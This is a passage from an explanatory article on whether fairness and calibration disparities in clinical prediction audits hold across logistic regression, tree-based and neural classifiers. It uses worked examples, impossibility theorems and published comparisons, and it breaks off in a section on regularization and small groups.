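# Do fairness and calibration findings hold across model classes? Linear, tree-based and neural classifiers in clinical audits

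## What fairness audits measure and how the three model families differ

A fairness audit of a clinical prediction model compares how well the model works in different groups of patients. The auditor runs the trained model on patients whose outcomes are already known, splits them into subgroups by a protected attribute such as race, sex or age, and computes the same performance measures in each subgroup. A difference between subgroups on one of these measures is called a subgroup disparity. Such audits are still uncommon. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites a systematic review of studies that used machine learning to identify conditions from health records, and only 5% of those studies assessed fairness.

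Suppose a hospital fits a logistic regression to its records, and an audit finds that the model misses more sick women than sick men. If boosted trees or a neural network trained on the same records would show the same gap, the cause is probably the data, the disease or the care patients received, and changing the algorithm will not help. If they would not, the gap comes from the model class (the family of classifiers that share a functional form), and another class might shrink it. Whether the gap persists depends partly on which measure the audit used and partly on what counts as the same gap.

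### From a risk score to a gap

Most clinical classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, which users read as the patient's probability of the outcome. To act on it, a clinic sets a threshold and flags every patient above it. Comparing flags with outcomes gives four counts, the confusion matrix. Here are two invented groups, scored by one model at one threshold:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
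| With the outcome, flagged (true positives, TP) | 160 | 70 |
| With the outcome, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 30 |
| Without the outcome, flagged (false positives, FP) | 80 | 135 |
| Without the outcome, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 720 | 765 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of patients who have the outcome, is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. The true positive rate (TPR) is TP/(TP + FN), which is 0.80 in A and 0.70 in B. The false positive rate (FPR) is FP/(FP + TN), which is 0.10 in A and 0.15 in B. The model flags 24% of group A and 20.5% of group B. The standard disparity measures that follow use A as the reference group.

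| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR(B) − TPR(A) | −0.10 |
| Equalized odds difference | larger of the absolute TPR gap and the absolute FPR gap | 0.10 |
| Average odds difference | ½ [(TPR(B) − TPR(A)) + (FPR(B) − FPR(A))] | −0.025 |
| Statistical parity difference | share flagged in B − share flagged in A | −0.035 |
| Disparate impact | share flagged in B ÷ share flagged in A | 0.85 |

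*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds as conditions that a classifier either meets or fails. Software packages turned them into distances. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, reports the larger of the two gaps, while IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) offers their average. In the example, the model misses more cases and raises more false alarms in group B, but the two gaps have opposite signs, so they mostly cancel in the average. Measures based only on flagging also show little disparity, because B's extra false alarms offset its missed patients in the count. Disparate impact, a ratio that Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness* defines in the same way, even passes the four-fifths rule of US employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse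 impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this rule as a general convention in fairness research. Toolkits also differ in signs and conventions, so two of them can report different numbers under the same name.

The right fairness measure for a clinic depends on the harm a mistake would cause. Gao and colleagues give the example of chest X-ray models, where the TPR gap matters most because a missed finding delays care. In rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, their other example, false positives and false negatives are both harmful. They find that statistical parity is rarely used in health work, because disease prevalence often differs between groups and forcing a model to flag each group at the same rate can hide a real association.

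Hardt and colleagues call these measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction, not on the predictor's functional form. AIF360, for example, takes a dataset of true labels, a dataset of predictions and a definition of the groups. An auditor can therefore apply the same measures to any model class, but a single audit table does not show whether another class would have produced the same results.

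### Calibration within a group

Error rates describe decisions. Calibration describes the score itself: among patients given a 10% risk, do about 10 in 100 have the event? Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, set out a ladder of increasingly strict versions. The lowest rung is calibration-in-the-large, the agreement between mean predicted risk and the observed event rate. The next brings in the calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too spread out or too bunched. To estimate it, the analyst fits

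log-odds(outcome) = α + β × log-odds(predicted risk)

and reads off β. A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, predictions are too extreme: too high for high-risk patients, too low for low-risk ones. Fixing β at 1 and estimating α alone gives a regression version of calibration-in-the-large, as *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* spells out; a negative α means that the model overestimates risk. Above these rungs sits the calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk across the whole range, and at the top a perfection, correct risks for every combination of predictor values, that Van Calster and colleagues call utopic.

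Machine-learning papers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, takes the absolute gap between mean predicted risk and event rate in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size. If 800 patients in group B have a predicted risk of 4% and an event rate of 5%, while the other 200 have a predicted risk of 35% and an event rate of 30%, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018. Calibration-in-the-large looks excellent because mean predicted risk is 10.2% against an event rate of 10%, but the slope of about 0.82 shows that the predictions are too extreme. ECE doesn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk, and its value depends on the choice of bins.

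Checking calibration within subgroups requires many patients. Van Calster and colleagues repeat a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a calibration curve, and they recommend using only the calibration intercept and slope for small datasets. Group B has 100 events, so it falls below the minimum for a curve.

Calibration also affects error rates. Van Calster and colleagues describe two cardiovascular risk models validated on two million UK patients. Both ranked patients about equally well. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random patient with the event scores above a random patient without it, was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But at the usual 20% risk threshold, QRISK2-2011 would flag 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham would flag 206 because it overestimated risk. Differences in calibration alone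 can therefore produce different TPR gaps when two model classes are compared at the same risk threshold. Comparing them at thresholds that flag equal numbers of patients removes much of this effect, and a study that does not report how it set its thresholds is hard to interpret.

### Why calibration and equal error rates collide

The two kinds of measure came into open conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tied the quantities together in one equation:

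FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Here p is the base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If groups A and B both have a PPV of two-thirds and a TPR of 0.80, then group A, with a base rate of 20%, has an FPR of 0.10, and group B, with a base rate of 10%, has an FPR of 0.044. This holds for any classifier, because the equation is a rearrangement of the confusion matrix. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

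Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a corresponding result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people with the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people without it. All three can hold exactly only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if at least one of those is approximately true.

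Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, gave a proof short enough to repeat. Call the average score among patients without the outcome the generalized false positive rate, and the average of one minus the score among patients with it the generalized false negative rate. In a calibrated group the mean score equals the base rate μ, and a line of algebra then gives

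generalized FNR = [(1 − μ)/μ] × generalized FPR

For group A, that is a line through the origin with slope 4, and for group B the slope is 9. The lines meet only at the origin, so the two groups can have equal error rates only if the model makes no errors. The algebra uses only the mean, so calibration-in-the-large within each group is enough to cause the conflict.

Calibration and equal error rates can be partly reconciled. Pleiss and colleagues showed that calibration can coexist with equality on one error type, but their method is hard to accept because it replaces the individual predictions for a random share of the better-served group with that group's base rate. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a more useful approach. The theorem constrains a single output, whereas a clinic uses two, a score and a yes-or-no flag. A calibrated score can yield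 equal TPR and FPR at one shared threshold t, provided that in every group the PPV is at least t and the NPV exceeds 1 − t. Suppose a model gives every patient in group A a risk of either 66.7% or 5.3%, and every patient in group B either 47.1% or 2.4%. With a suitable distribution of patients across these scores, the scores are exactly calibrated in both groups, and a threshold of 40% produces a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in both. However, a flag then means a two-in-three risk in group A and less than a one-in-two risk in group B. Ordinary training will not usually produce such scores. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible predictor that uses group membership is calibrated in every group and in general has unequal error rates.

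Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their theorem holds however the score is computed, so no model class escapes it. Model classes can still differ in how they split the unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived the terms of the split for any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole:

net miscalibration between groups + net imbalance in scores = mean squared error × difference in group share

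The last factor is the share of one group among patients with the outcome minus its share among patients without, so it depends only on the data. Two equally accurate model classes fitted to the same records therefore have the same total, but it can be split differently among the terms. Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on the COMPAS data with logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting, and the totals were close to the predicted values. They recalibrated every model first, which audits of off-the-shelf models often do not do. Because the terms are signed, a small total can also hide large violations that offset each other.

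A similar constraint applies to the threshold measures. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) implies that the absolute statistical parity difference plus the equalized odds difference is at least the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR) in either group. In the worked example, this lower bound is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, and the model's sum is 0.135. A different model class might reduce the sum, but it cannot bring it below 0.07 without becoming a worse classifier.

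### How each family turns patient data into a risk

Logistic regression gives each predictor one coefficient. The model multiplies the patient's values by their coefficients and adds the products to an intercept. The sum is the log-odds of the outcome, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−sum)) converts into a risk. Fitting means finding the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable, often with a penalty that shrinks them towards zero. Except in degenerate cases, this problem has one solution, so two analysts with the same data and settings get the same model. Because the model only adds these products, ten more years of age shift the log-odds by the same amount in every patient, unless the analyst includes a term such as the product of age and sex. If a blood marker predicts the outcome strongly in men and weakly in women, its single coefficient falls between the values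 that would fit each group, generally closer to the value for the group that supplies more information.

Tree-based models divide patients by cut-points. A single decision tree might separate patients with high creatinine from the rest, then split the high group at age 70, and continue until each patient reaches a final group, or leaf, whose event rate is the predicted risk. One tree is unstable, so practitioners combine hundreds. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the patients, considers a random subset of predictors at each split, and averages the results. Boosting fits each new, usually shallow tree to the errors left by the earlier trees, adds a fraction of its output to a running total on the log-odds scale, and converts the final total into a risk. Both methods find thresholds and interactions that nobody specified. For example, a split on sex followed by a split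 on creatinine lets creatinine count for more in men. But each split needs enough patients to support it, so the model can miss a pattern peculiar to a small subgroup.

A feed-forward neural network passes the patient's values through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, commonly one that sets negative values to zero, and the results become the inputs of the next layer. The final unit is a logistic regression on the previous layer's outputs, so a network with no hidden layers is ordinary logistic regression. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the prediction error on successive batches of patients. Many sets of weights fit about equally well, and which set results depends on the random start, the order of the batches and when training stops. Two networks trained with the same code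 on the same patients can therefore give different predictions for the same patient. Random forests also vary in this way, but less.

In theory, the three families differ most when the relation between predictors and outcome varies between groups and the data are rich enough for a model to learn this variation. When the relation is nearly additive and similar across groups, all three can approximate the same risks, so their audits should give similar results. In small samples, flexible models fit noise, which makes their predictions too extreme.

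### Four senses in which a finding can hold

"The disparity persists across models" can mean several things, and studies seldom specify which. The table uses invented true positive rates for three groups, with A as the reference. Its verdict column applies the range from −0.1 to 0.1, which Holistic AI's *Binary Classification* documentation calls the "fair area" for the equal opportunity difference.

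| Model class | TPR, A | TPR, B | TPR, C | Gap, B − A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.73 | −0.12 | fail |
| Boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.75 | −0.06 | pass |
| Neural network | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 | −0.11 | fail |

A finding holds in the sense of *same direction* if the same group is worse off under every model, as B is relative to A under all three models. It holds in the sense of *same ordering* if all the groups keep their rank, which fails here because C replaces B in last place under the boosted trees. *Similar size* requires gaps of comparable magnitude. The logistic regression and the network meet this criterion, but the boosted trees' gap is only half as large. *Same verdict* requires every model to be on the same side of a chosen cutoff. The same four criteria apply to calibration, where direction means that the models overestimate or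 underestimate risk for the same group, and size can be a difference in slope or ECE.

Two results can agree in one of these senses and disagree in another. Gaps of −0.12 and −0.30 receive the same verdict but differ widely in size, while gaps of −0.09 and −0.11 are nearly the same size but receive opposite verdicts. Gaps of +0.01 and −0.01 have opposite directions, but the difference is too small to matter. Of the four senses, the verdict is the most fragile and also the most likely to determine whether a hospital deploys a model. A researcher studying unequal care may need only the direction, while someone choosing between two classifiers needs the size.

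All these comparisons are subject to sampling error. In the first worked example, group B's TPR is based on 100 patients and group A's on 200. A 95% confidence interval for the gap of −0.10 runs from about −0.21 to just above zero, so it does not quite rule out equal TPRs. Comparing two models on the same patients helps, because chance variation in who is in the test set affects both models in largely the same way. The difference between the two models' gaps is therefore often estimated more precisely than either gap alone, but an analyst has to compute a confidence interval for that difference directly rather than check whether the two separate intervals overlap.

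## The case that disparities come from the data and appear in every model class

Suppose an audit covered so many patients that sampling error no longer mattered. On one view, logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network would then show almost the same gaps, because all three estimate the same quantity. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call it the true risk:

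r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x)

The quantity r(x) is the share of patients with recorded features x who have the outcome. It depends on the population and on which features the hospital records, not on the model. The usual training criteria, log loss and squared error, are lowest on average when the score equals r(x). Any model class that is flexible enough to represent r(x), and has enough data to learn it, will therefore produce scores close to r(x).

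### How accurate risks produce unequal error rates

Suppose a clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients. In group A, half the patients have a true risk of 0.2 and half have a true risk of 0.6. In group B, 80% have a true risk of 0.2 and 20% have a true risk of 0.6. The model gives every patient a score equal to their true risk, and the clinic flags everyone with a score above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
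|---|---|---|
| Patients with risk 0.2 (not flagged) | 500 | 800 |
| Patients with risk 0.6 (flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| With the outcome | 100 + 300 = 400 | 160 + 120 = 280 |
| Without the outcome | 400 + 200 = 600 | 640 + 80 = 720 |
| TPR | 300/400 = 0.75 | 120/280 = 0.43 |
| FPR | 200/600 = 0.33 | 80/720 = 0.11 |
| PPV | 300/500 = 0.60 | 120/200 = 0.60 |

The model misses a quarter of the cases in group A and more than half in group B. An auditor would report an equal opportunity difference of −0.32, well outside Holistic AI's band of ±0.1. Yet in both groups, the model flags patients with a risk of 0.6, and flagged patients have a 60% risk. Any other model that has learned the true risks flags the same patients and has the same gap, whatever its class.

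Corbett-Davies and Goel call this effect infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, so it depends on both where the clinic sets the threshold and how far patients lie from it. Equal base rates would not remove the problem. A third group of 1,000 patients who all had a risk of 0.4 would have the same base rate as group A, but the model would flag none of them, so the group's TPR would be zero.

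To equalize the rates by raising group B's TPR to 0.75, the clinic would need 210 true positives in that group instead of 120. The extra 90 can come only from patients with a risk of 0.2, so the clinic would have to flag 450 of them, even though it does not flag group A patients with the same risk. Group B's FPR would rise from 0.11 to 0.61. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to requiring equal error rates because doing so often means treating low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or the reverse.

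The argument holds even if a model only approximates the true risks. In the example, any model that scores the low-risk patients below 0.5 and the high-risk patients above it produces the same table. More generally, if a model's mean squared error exceeds the lowest attainable value by e, at most a fraction e/d² of patients have scores that are off by d or more. With an excess of 0.0004, at most 4% of patients have scores that are off by 0.1 or more. Smaller errors cannot change a flag in this example, so two such models, of any class, would disagree on the flags of at most 8% of patients. The guarantee is much weaker when many patients have true risks close to the threshold, because tiny differences between models then change many flags.

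We should not expect a better model to close the gap in error rates either. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) shows that, under fairly mild conditions, as a score's average loss approaches the lowest possible, patients with the same score come to have the same event rate in every group, while the violation of equal error rates grows. Training without a fairness constraint therefore favours calibration within groups. If logistic regression and boosted trees are both close to the optimum, their audits should agree, but if one is clearly more accurate, it may well show the larger gap in error rates.

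### Auditing a model that is already optimal

Pfohl and colleagues found that average performance can differ between groups even when the data represent the population well and the model is as good as it can be. Auditors can therefore be misled when they read a gap as a sign that something is wrong with the model, as they usually do. The paper uses causal diagrams to describe several ways in which groups can differ, and optimal prediction does not guarantee equal average performance under any of them. Under covariate shift, the distribution of features differs between groups, but the same features carry the same risk in every group, as in the worked example. Under outcome shift, the features have the same distribution but carry different risks. Under label shift, one group has the disease more often, but the disease looks the same in both. Under presentation shift, the disease is equally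 common in both groups but looks different.

Pfohl and colleagues simulated two groups with one numerical feature, using 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing. They fitted gradient-boosted trees in three ways: on the feature alone, with group membership as an extra input, and separately in each group. In the covariate-shift setting, the log-odds of the outcome equal half the feature's value in both groups. The feature has a standard deviation of 1 and averages −2 in one group and 0 in the other. These distributions determine the gap in TPR before any model is trained. At their threshold of 0.5, the true risks give a TPR of about 0.04 in the first group and 0.60 in the second.

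The fitted models behaved largely as the theory predicts. Models that used group membership were calibrated in both groups in every setting. Models without it were miscalibrated within the groups wherever the same feature value corresponded to a different risk in each group, except when the groups' feature values overlapped so little that the feature itself identified the group.

Pfohl and colleagues also proposed a check for whether differences in risk explain a performance gap. The auditor reweights the whole test population until its score distribution matches one subgroup's, then compares the reweighted performance with the subgroup's own. In the example above, similarly reweighting group A from a 50/50 split to 80/20 lowers its TPR to 0.43 and its FPR to 0.11, matching group B's values. In the simulation, the difference that remained after reweighting was statistically indistinguishable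 from zero wherever the model was calibrated within groups. All the models were boosted trees, so the experiment supports the theory behind the data-first view but does not compare model classes.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

The argument so far takes the outcome Y as given. If the records measure the outcome differently in different groups, every model that accurately predicts the recorded outcome reproduces the error. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias. In their example, if police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, a model that predicts arrests accurately will overstate the reoffending risk of the group arrested at the higher rate.

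The best-known medical case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

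The algorithm did not use race. It predicted next year's medical spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending understates their illness. As reasons for the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to the way the health system treats Black patients. The algorithm would have passed an audit against costs, but ranking patients so that equal scores meant equal health would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A simple check against illness can also miss the problem. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues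 (2026) used a synthetic version of these data and found no detectable overall error, but predictions were too low for the sickest patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the same patients in the same way, changing only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, the share was 26.7%. The predictors were otherwise similar, and each predicted the others' targets reasonably well. The experiment did not vary the model class, so it cannot show that the choice of target always matters more than the model class. But it does show that replacing a regression with a neural network would not have helped here, because a more accurate model would still have predicted cost.

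### Two comparisons outside medicine

Direct tests of the data-first view hold the data fixed and vary the model class. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) did this with logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, four about credit and one about income. They mainly studied recourse, the change a refused applicant would need to make for the model to approve them. They measured how large the change was, how many features it involved and how far past the threshold it took the applicant. For each measure, they computed the excess burden on the unprivileged group, counting any gap in that group's favour as zero.

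The burdens did not differ significantly between the three model classes. Friedman tests, which compare rankings within each dataset, gave p-values of 0.058 for the size of the change, 0.836 for the number of features and 0.289 for the margin. Cavus and Yardimci conclude that model complexity does not by itself determine recourse disparities. Five datasets are too few to support that conclusion, because only a fairly consistent ranking of the classes could have reached significance, and the p-value for the size of the change came close. On the Taiwanese credit data, the excess burden was 0.78 features under logistic regression and 0.15 under boosting.

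The ordinary fairness measures reported before mitigation are more informative. Each ratio in the table is the unprivileged group's value divided by the privileged group's, and a positive prediction is the favourable one. LR is logistic regression, RF is random forest and GB is gradient boosting.

| Dataset | Disparate impact: LR | RF | GB | TPR ratio: LR | RF | GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
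| German Credit | 0.967 | 0.995 | 0.857 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.884 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.570 | 0.690 | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.767 | 0.842 |
| FICO HELOC | 1.777 | 1.672 | 1.654 | 1.331 | 1.221 | 1.247 |
| Give Me Credit | 0.998 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.987 |
| Adult Income | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.326 | 0.925 | 0.912 | 0.924 |

On every dataset, all three model classes agreed on whether each ratio was above or below 1, although some ratios are too close to 1 for the direction of the disparity to mean much. The classes also agreed on every dataset about whether disparate impact fell within the acceptable range of 0.80 to 1.25 that Cavus and Yardimci used. For the TPR ratio, they agreed on three datasets. On the Taiwanese data only boosting passed, and on the home-equity data (FICO HELOC) only logistic regression failed. The Adult Income results come closest to what the true-risk argument predicts,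 because three very different algorithms produced nearly identical ratios. On the Taiwanese data, the size of the disparity varied enough between classes to matter to a lender.

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, add a neural network to the comparison. They fitted logistic regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a network with one hidden layer to 446,902 mortgage applications filed in New York State in 2017. The models predicted whether the lender declined the application, without using the applicant's race. Atif and Giudici ranked applicants by the absolute error of their predicted probability, then tested whether errors accumulated differently in the two racial groups than they would if the race labels were randomly shuffled. The test rejected fairness for all four models with p = 0.0005, the smallest value possible with 2,000 shuffles.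 They take this as conclusive evidence that the unfairness comes from the data.

Their conventional measures vary widely, though. The last two columns below follow from the reported differences and ratios.

| Model | Equal opportunity difference | Statistical parity difference | Disparate impact | Implied share flagged, majority | Implied share flagged, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.020 | 0.015 | 11.41 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
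| Neural network | 0.039 | 0.039 | 2.45 | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.077 | 0.071 | 2.79 | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| Random forest | 0.157 | 0.207 | 1.69 | 30% | 51% |

All four models predict refusal more often for the minority group, but the equal opportunity difference is almost eight times as large for the random forest as for logistic regression. Most of this spread probably has little to do with model class. Atif and Giudici used class weights for the random forest but not for logistic regression, and these weights make each declined application count for more, which pushes scores upwards. As a result, the random forest flags about a third of all applicants, while logistic regression flags hardly anyone. When a model flags hardly anyone, the differences between groups are small in every rate, but disparate impact can still be very large because it is a ratio with a tiny denominator.

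The four rejections are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the test could reject fairness even for a perfect model. Such a model's expected absolute error for a person with risk r is 2r(1 − r). The refusal rates in the study's full and group-balanced samples imply that lenders declined about 31% of minority applications and 17% of the others. If everyone in a group had that group's average risk, the expected errors would be 0.43 and 0.28, and with some 134,000 applications in the test set, the test would reject fairness. The shared result therefore fits the true-risk account, but it could not have revealed an additional flaw specific to one model class. The target raises the same problem as medical spending did, because the models were trained on lenders' past decisions, so any bias in those decisions would affect all four.

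### Where the argument fails

The argument above depends on the model being close to the true risk in each group, which good overall accuracy does not ensure. In the worked example, the model can be badly wrong about at most 4% of all patients. If group B makes up 10% of patients, that entire 4% could fall in group B, and the model could be badly wrong about 40% of the group while remaining accurate overall. Regressions and trees handle small groups differently, so their errors there may differ.

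Pfohl and colleagues found a likely example of this in California census data, where the task was to predict income above $50,000. Their smallest group, labelled "Other", had 8,910 of about 950,000 people. Boosted trees remained miscalibrated for this group even with race and ethnicity among the inputs, and fitting a separate model for the group reduced the miscalibration. They suggest that the group's small share of the data was responsible. If so, even a very large dataset did not allow a flexible model to estimate the true probabilities accurately for every group.

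More data will not correct a model whose form is wrong. In the outcome-shift setting of Pfohl and colleagues' simulation, a one-unit rise in the feature adds 0.5 to the log-odds in one group and subtracts 1 in the other. Boosted trees with group membership as an input can learn both slopes, but a logistic regression without an interaction term will be wrong in at least one group at any sample size. Audits of the two model classes would therefore differ even on identical data. The reweighting check is of limited help because, as Pfohl and colleagues warn, it cannot always distinguish poor fit from a gap inherent in the data.

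*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in clinical data. Simple logistic models based on age and Killip class, a grading of heart failure after a heart attack, tended to have larger and more numerous extreme calibration errors in subgroups than a generalized additive model and a random forest that used more predictors. Allowing age and Killip class to interact did not fix this. Part of the difference may come from the limited information in two predictors rather than from the logistic form.

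Missing information also weakens the data-first view, because the true risk is defined relative to the recorded features, which may describe one group less well than another. Suppose the records could no longer separate group B's high-risk patients from its low-risk ones. The best available score for everyone in the group would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. That score is calibrated, but the model would flag nobody in the group, and its TPR would fall from 0.43 to zero. Every model class would show this gap, but the cause would be poor records, and better data could remove it. Finding the same disparity under three algorithms therefore does not show that the disparity reflects the disease.

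Leaving out the protected attribute can make disparities from the data worse. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, records captured family history less completely for Black participants, and a race-blind model underpredicted their risk. Adding race improved calibration, and Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. Dropping the attribute also does not reliably remove gaps in error rates. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of opioid treatment, subgroup gaps persisted after all four models were retrained without sensitive attributes.

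## The case that the choice of model class changes the disparities

Two models that both estimate the true risk well will show much the same gaps. In small groups, though, models often estimate it badly, and each model class has its own way of going wrong. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separated the part of a gap that another model could change from the part that it could not. They split a model's expected error in each group into three terms. Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible predictor would make. Bias (B), in the statistical sense, measures how far the model's average prediction over many training samples lies from the best one. Variance (V) comes from the scatter of individual trained models around that average. The gap between two groups is then

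gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

Noise depends only on the data, so it cancels when an auditor compares two models on the same patients. Any difference in their gaps between patient groups must come from bias or variance. The cancellation is exact for squared error but only approximate for error rates, because the noise term is multiplied by a weight that depends on how often the model's prediction matches the best possible prediction. A model too simple for one group's pattern has high bias in that group, while a flexible model has high variance in a group with few patients.

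### One slope for two groups

Suppose 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, and half of each group carries a blood marker. In group A the risk is 0.1 without the marker and 0.5 with it. In group B the marker means nothing, and the risk is 0.3 either way. Both groups therefore have a base rate of 30%. The analyst gives the model two inputs, the marker and group membership, and fits an additive logistic regression:

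log-odds(risk) = a + b × marker + c × group

Fitting by maximum likelihood makes the mean prediction equal the event rate in group A, in group B and among marker carriers. The event rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48 among carriers and 0.12 among everyone else. Because the groups have the same base rate, setting c to zero satisfies all these conditions. The fitted model therefore predicts a risk of 0.48 for every carrier and 0.12 for everyone else, regardless of group.

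A decision tree would split on the marker first, because splitting on group alone separates nothing, and would then split each half by group. With plenty of data, the predictions are as follows.

| | Patients per 1,000 | True risk | Additive logistic regression | Tree with four leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, no marker | 450 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Group A, marker | 450 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
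| Group B, no marker | 50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Group B, marker | 50 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The logistic model is off by 0.02 in group A and by 0.18 in group B. Its mean prediction in group B is exactly right, so it would pass a check of calibration-in-the-large, but its calibration slope there is zero. The gap in mean squared error between the groups is 0.072 under the logistic model and 0.040 under the tree. The 0.040 comes from noise, which both models share, and the other 0.032 comes from bias that the tree removes.

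Error rates behave differently. At a threshold of 0.4, both models flag the carriers in group A, for a TPR of 0.83. The logistic model also flags the carriers in group B, for a TPR of 0.50, but the tree flags nobody in that group. The equal opportunity difference is therefore −0.33 for the logistic model and −0.83 for the tree, even though the tree's risks are perfect. At a threshold of 0.2, the tree flags everyone in group B and its difference becomes +0.17, while the logistic model's stays at −0.33, so the worse-off group is B under the logistic model but A under the tree.

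The additive form is at fault, and the analyst can change it. A logistic regression with a marker-by-group term would reproduce the tree's predictions, and a neural network with a hidden layer could learn them too. But for the regression, the analyst has to think of the term, and with dozens of predictors and several protected attributes there are many candidates.

In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) found that including group membership in a clinical model can make its predictions worse for some groups. They fitted logistic regressions for sleep apnoea to data from 1,152 patients, with and without indicators for sex and age group. The indicators cut the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% among women aged 60 and over and from 23.9% to 26.7% among men under 30. On four of six clinical datasets, at least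 one group got significantly worse predictions from logistic regression with such indicators than it would have got from a model that ignored group membership or by reporting a different group.

More flexible classes, such as random forests and neural networks, also left some groups worse off. The best remedy depended on the model class. For one intensive-care dataset, logistic regression did best with an indicator for every combination of sex and age, and neural networks did best with a separate model for each combination. For another, logistic regression did best with the separate models and neural networks did best with the indicators.

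### How many patients a pattern needs

A tree can only treat group B separately if the sample includes enough group B patients. In a sample of 1,000, each of group B's leaves holds 50 people. If the analyst requires at least 100 patients per leaf, the tree stops after its first split and predicts 0.12 and 0.48, the same as the additive logistic regression. If the analyst allows 50, the event rate in each group B leaf has a standard error of about 0.065, so in most samples the predicted risk falls between 0.17 and 0.43. That standard error is large, but still smaller than the logistic model's error of 0.18. It would exceed 0.18 only if the leaf held about six patients or fewer.

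Regularization, which limits a model's complexity to prevent it from fitting noise, also disadvantages small groups. A common form penalizes large coefficients. It keeps roughly I/(I + λ) of an effect, where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the information in the data about that effect, which grows in proportion to the number of patients. A penalty that keeps 90% of an effect estimated from 900 patients therefore keeps only half of the same effect estimated from 100. Tuning the penalty for overall accuracy does little to prevent this, because a small group has little influence on overall accuracy.

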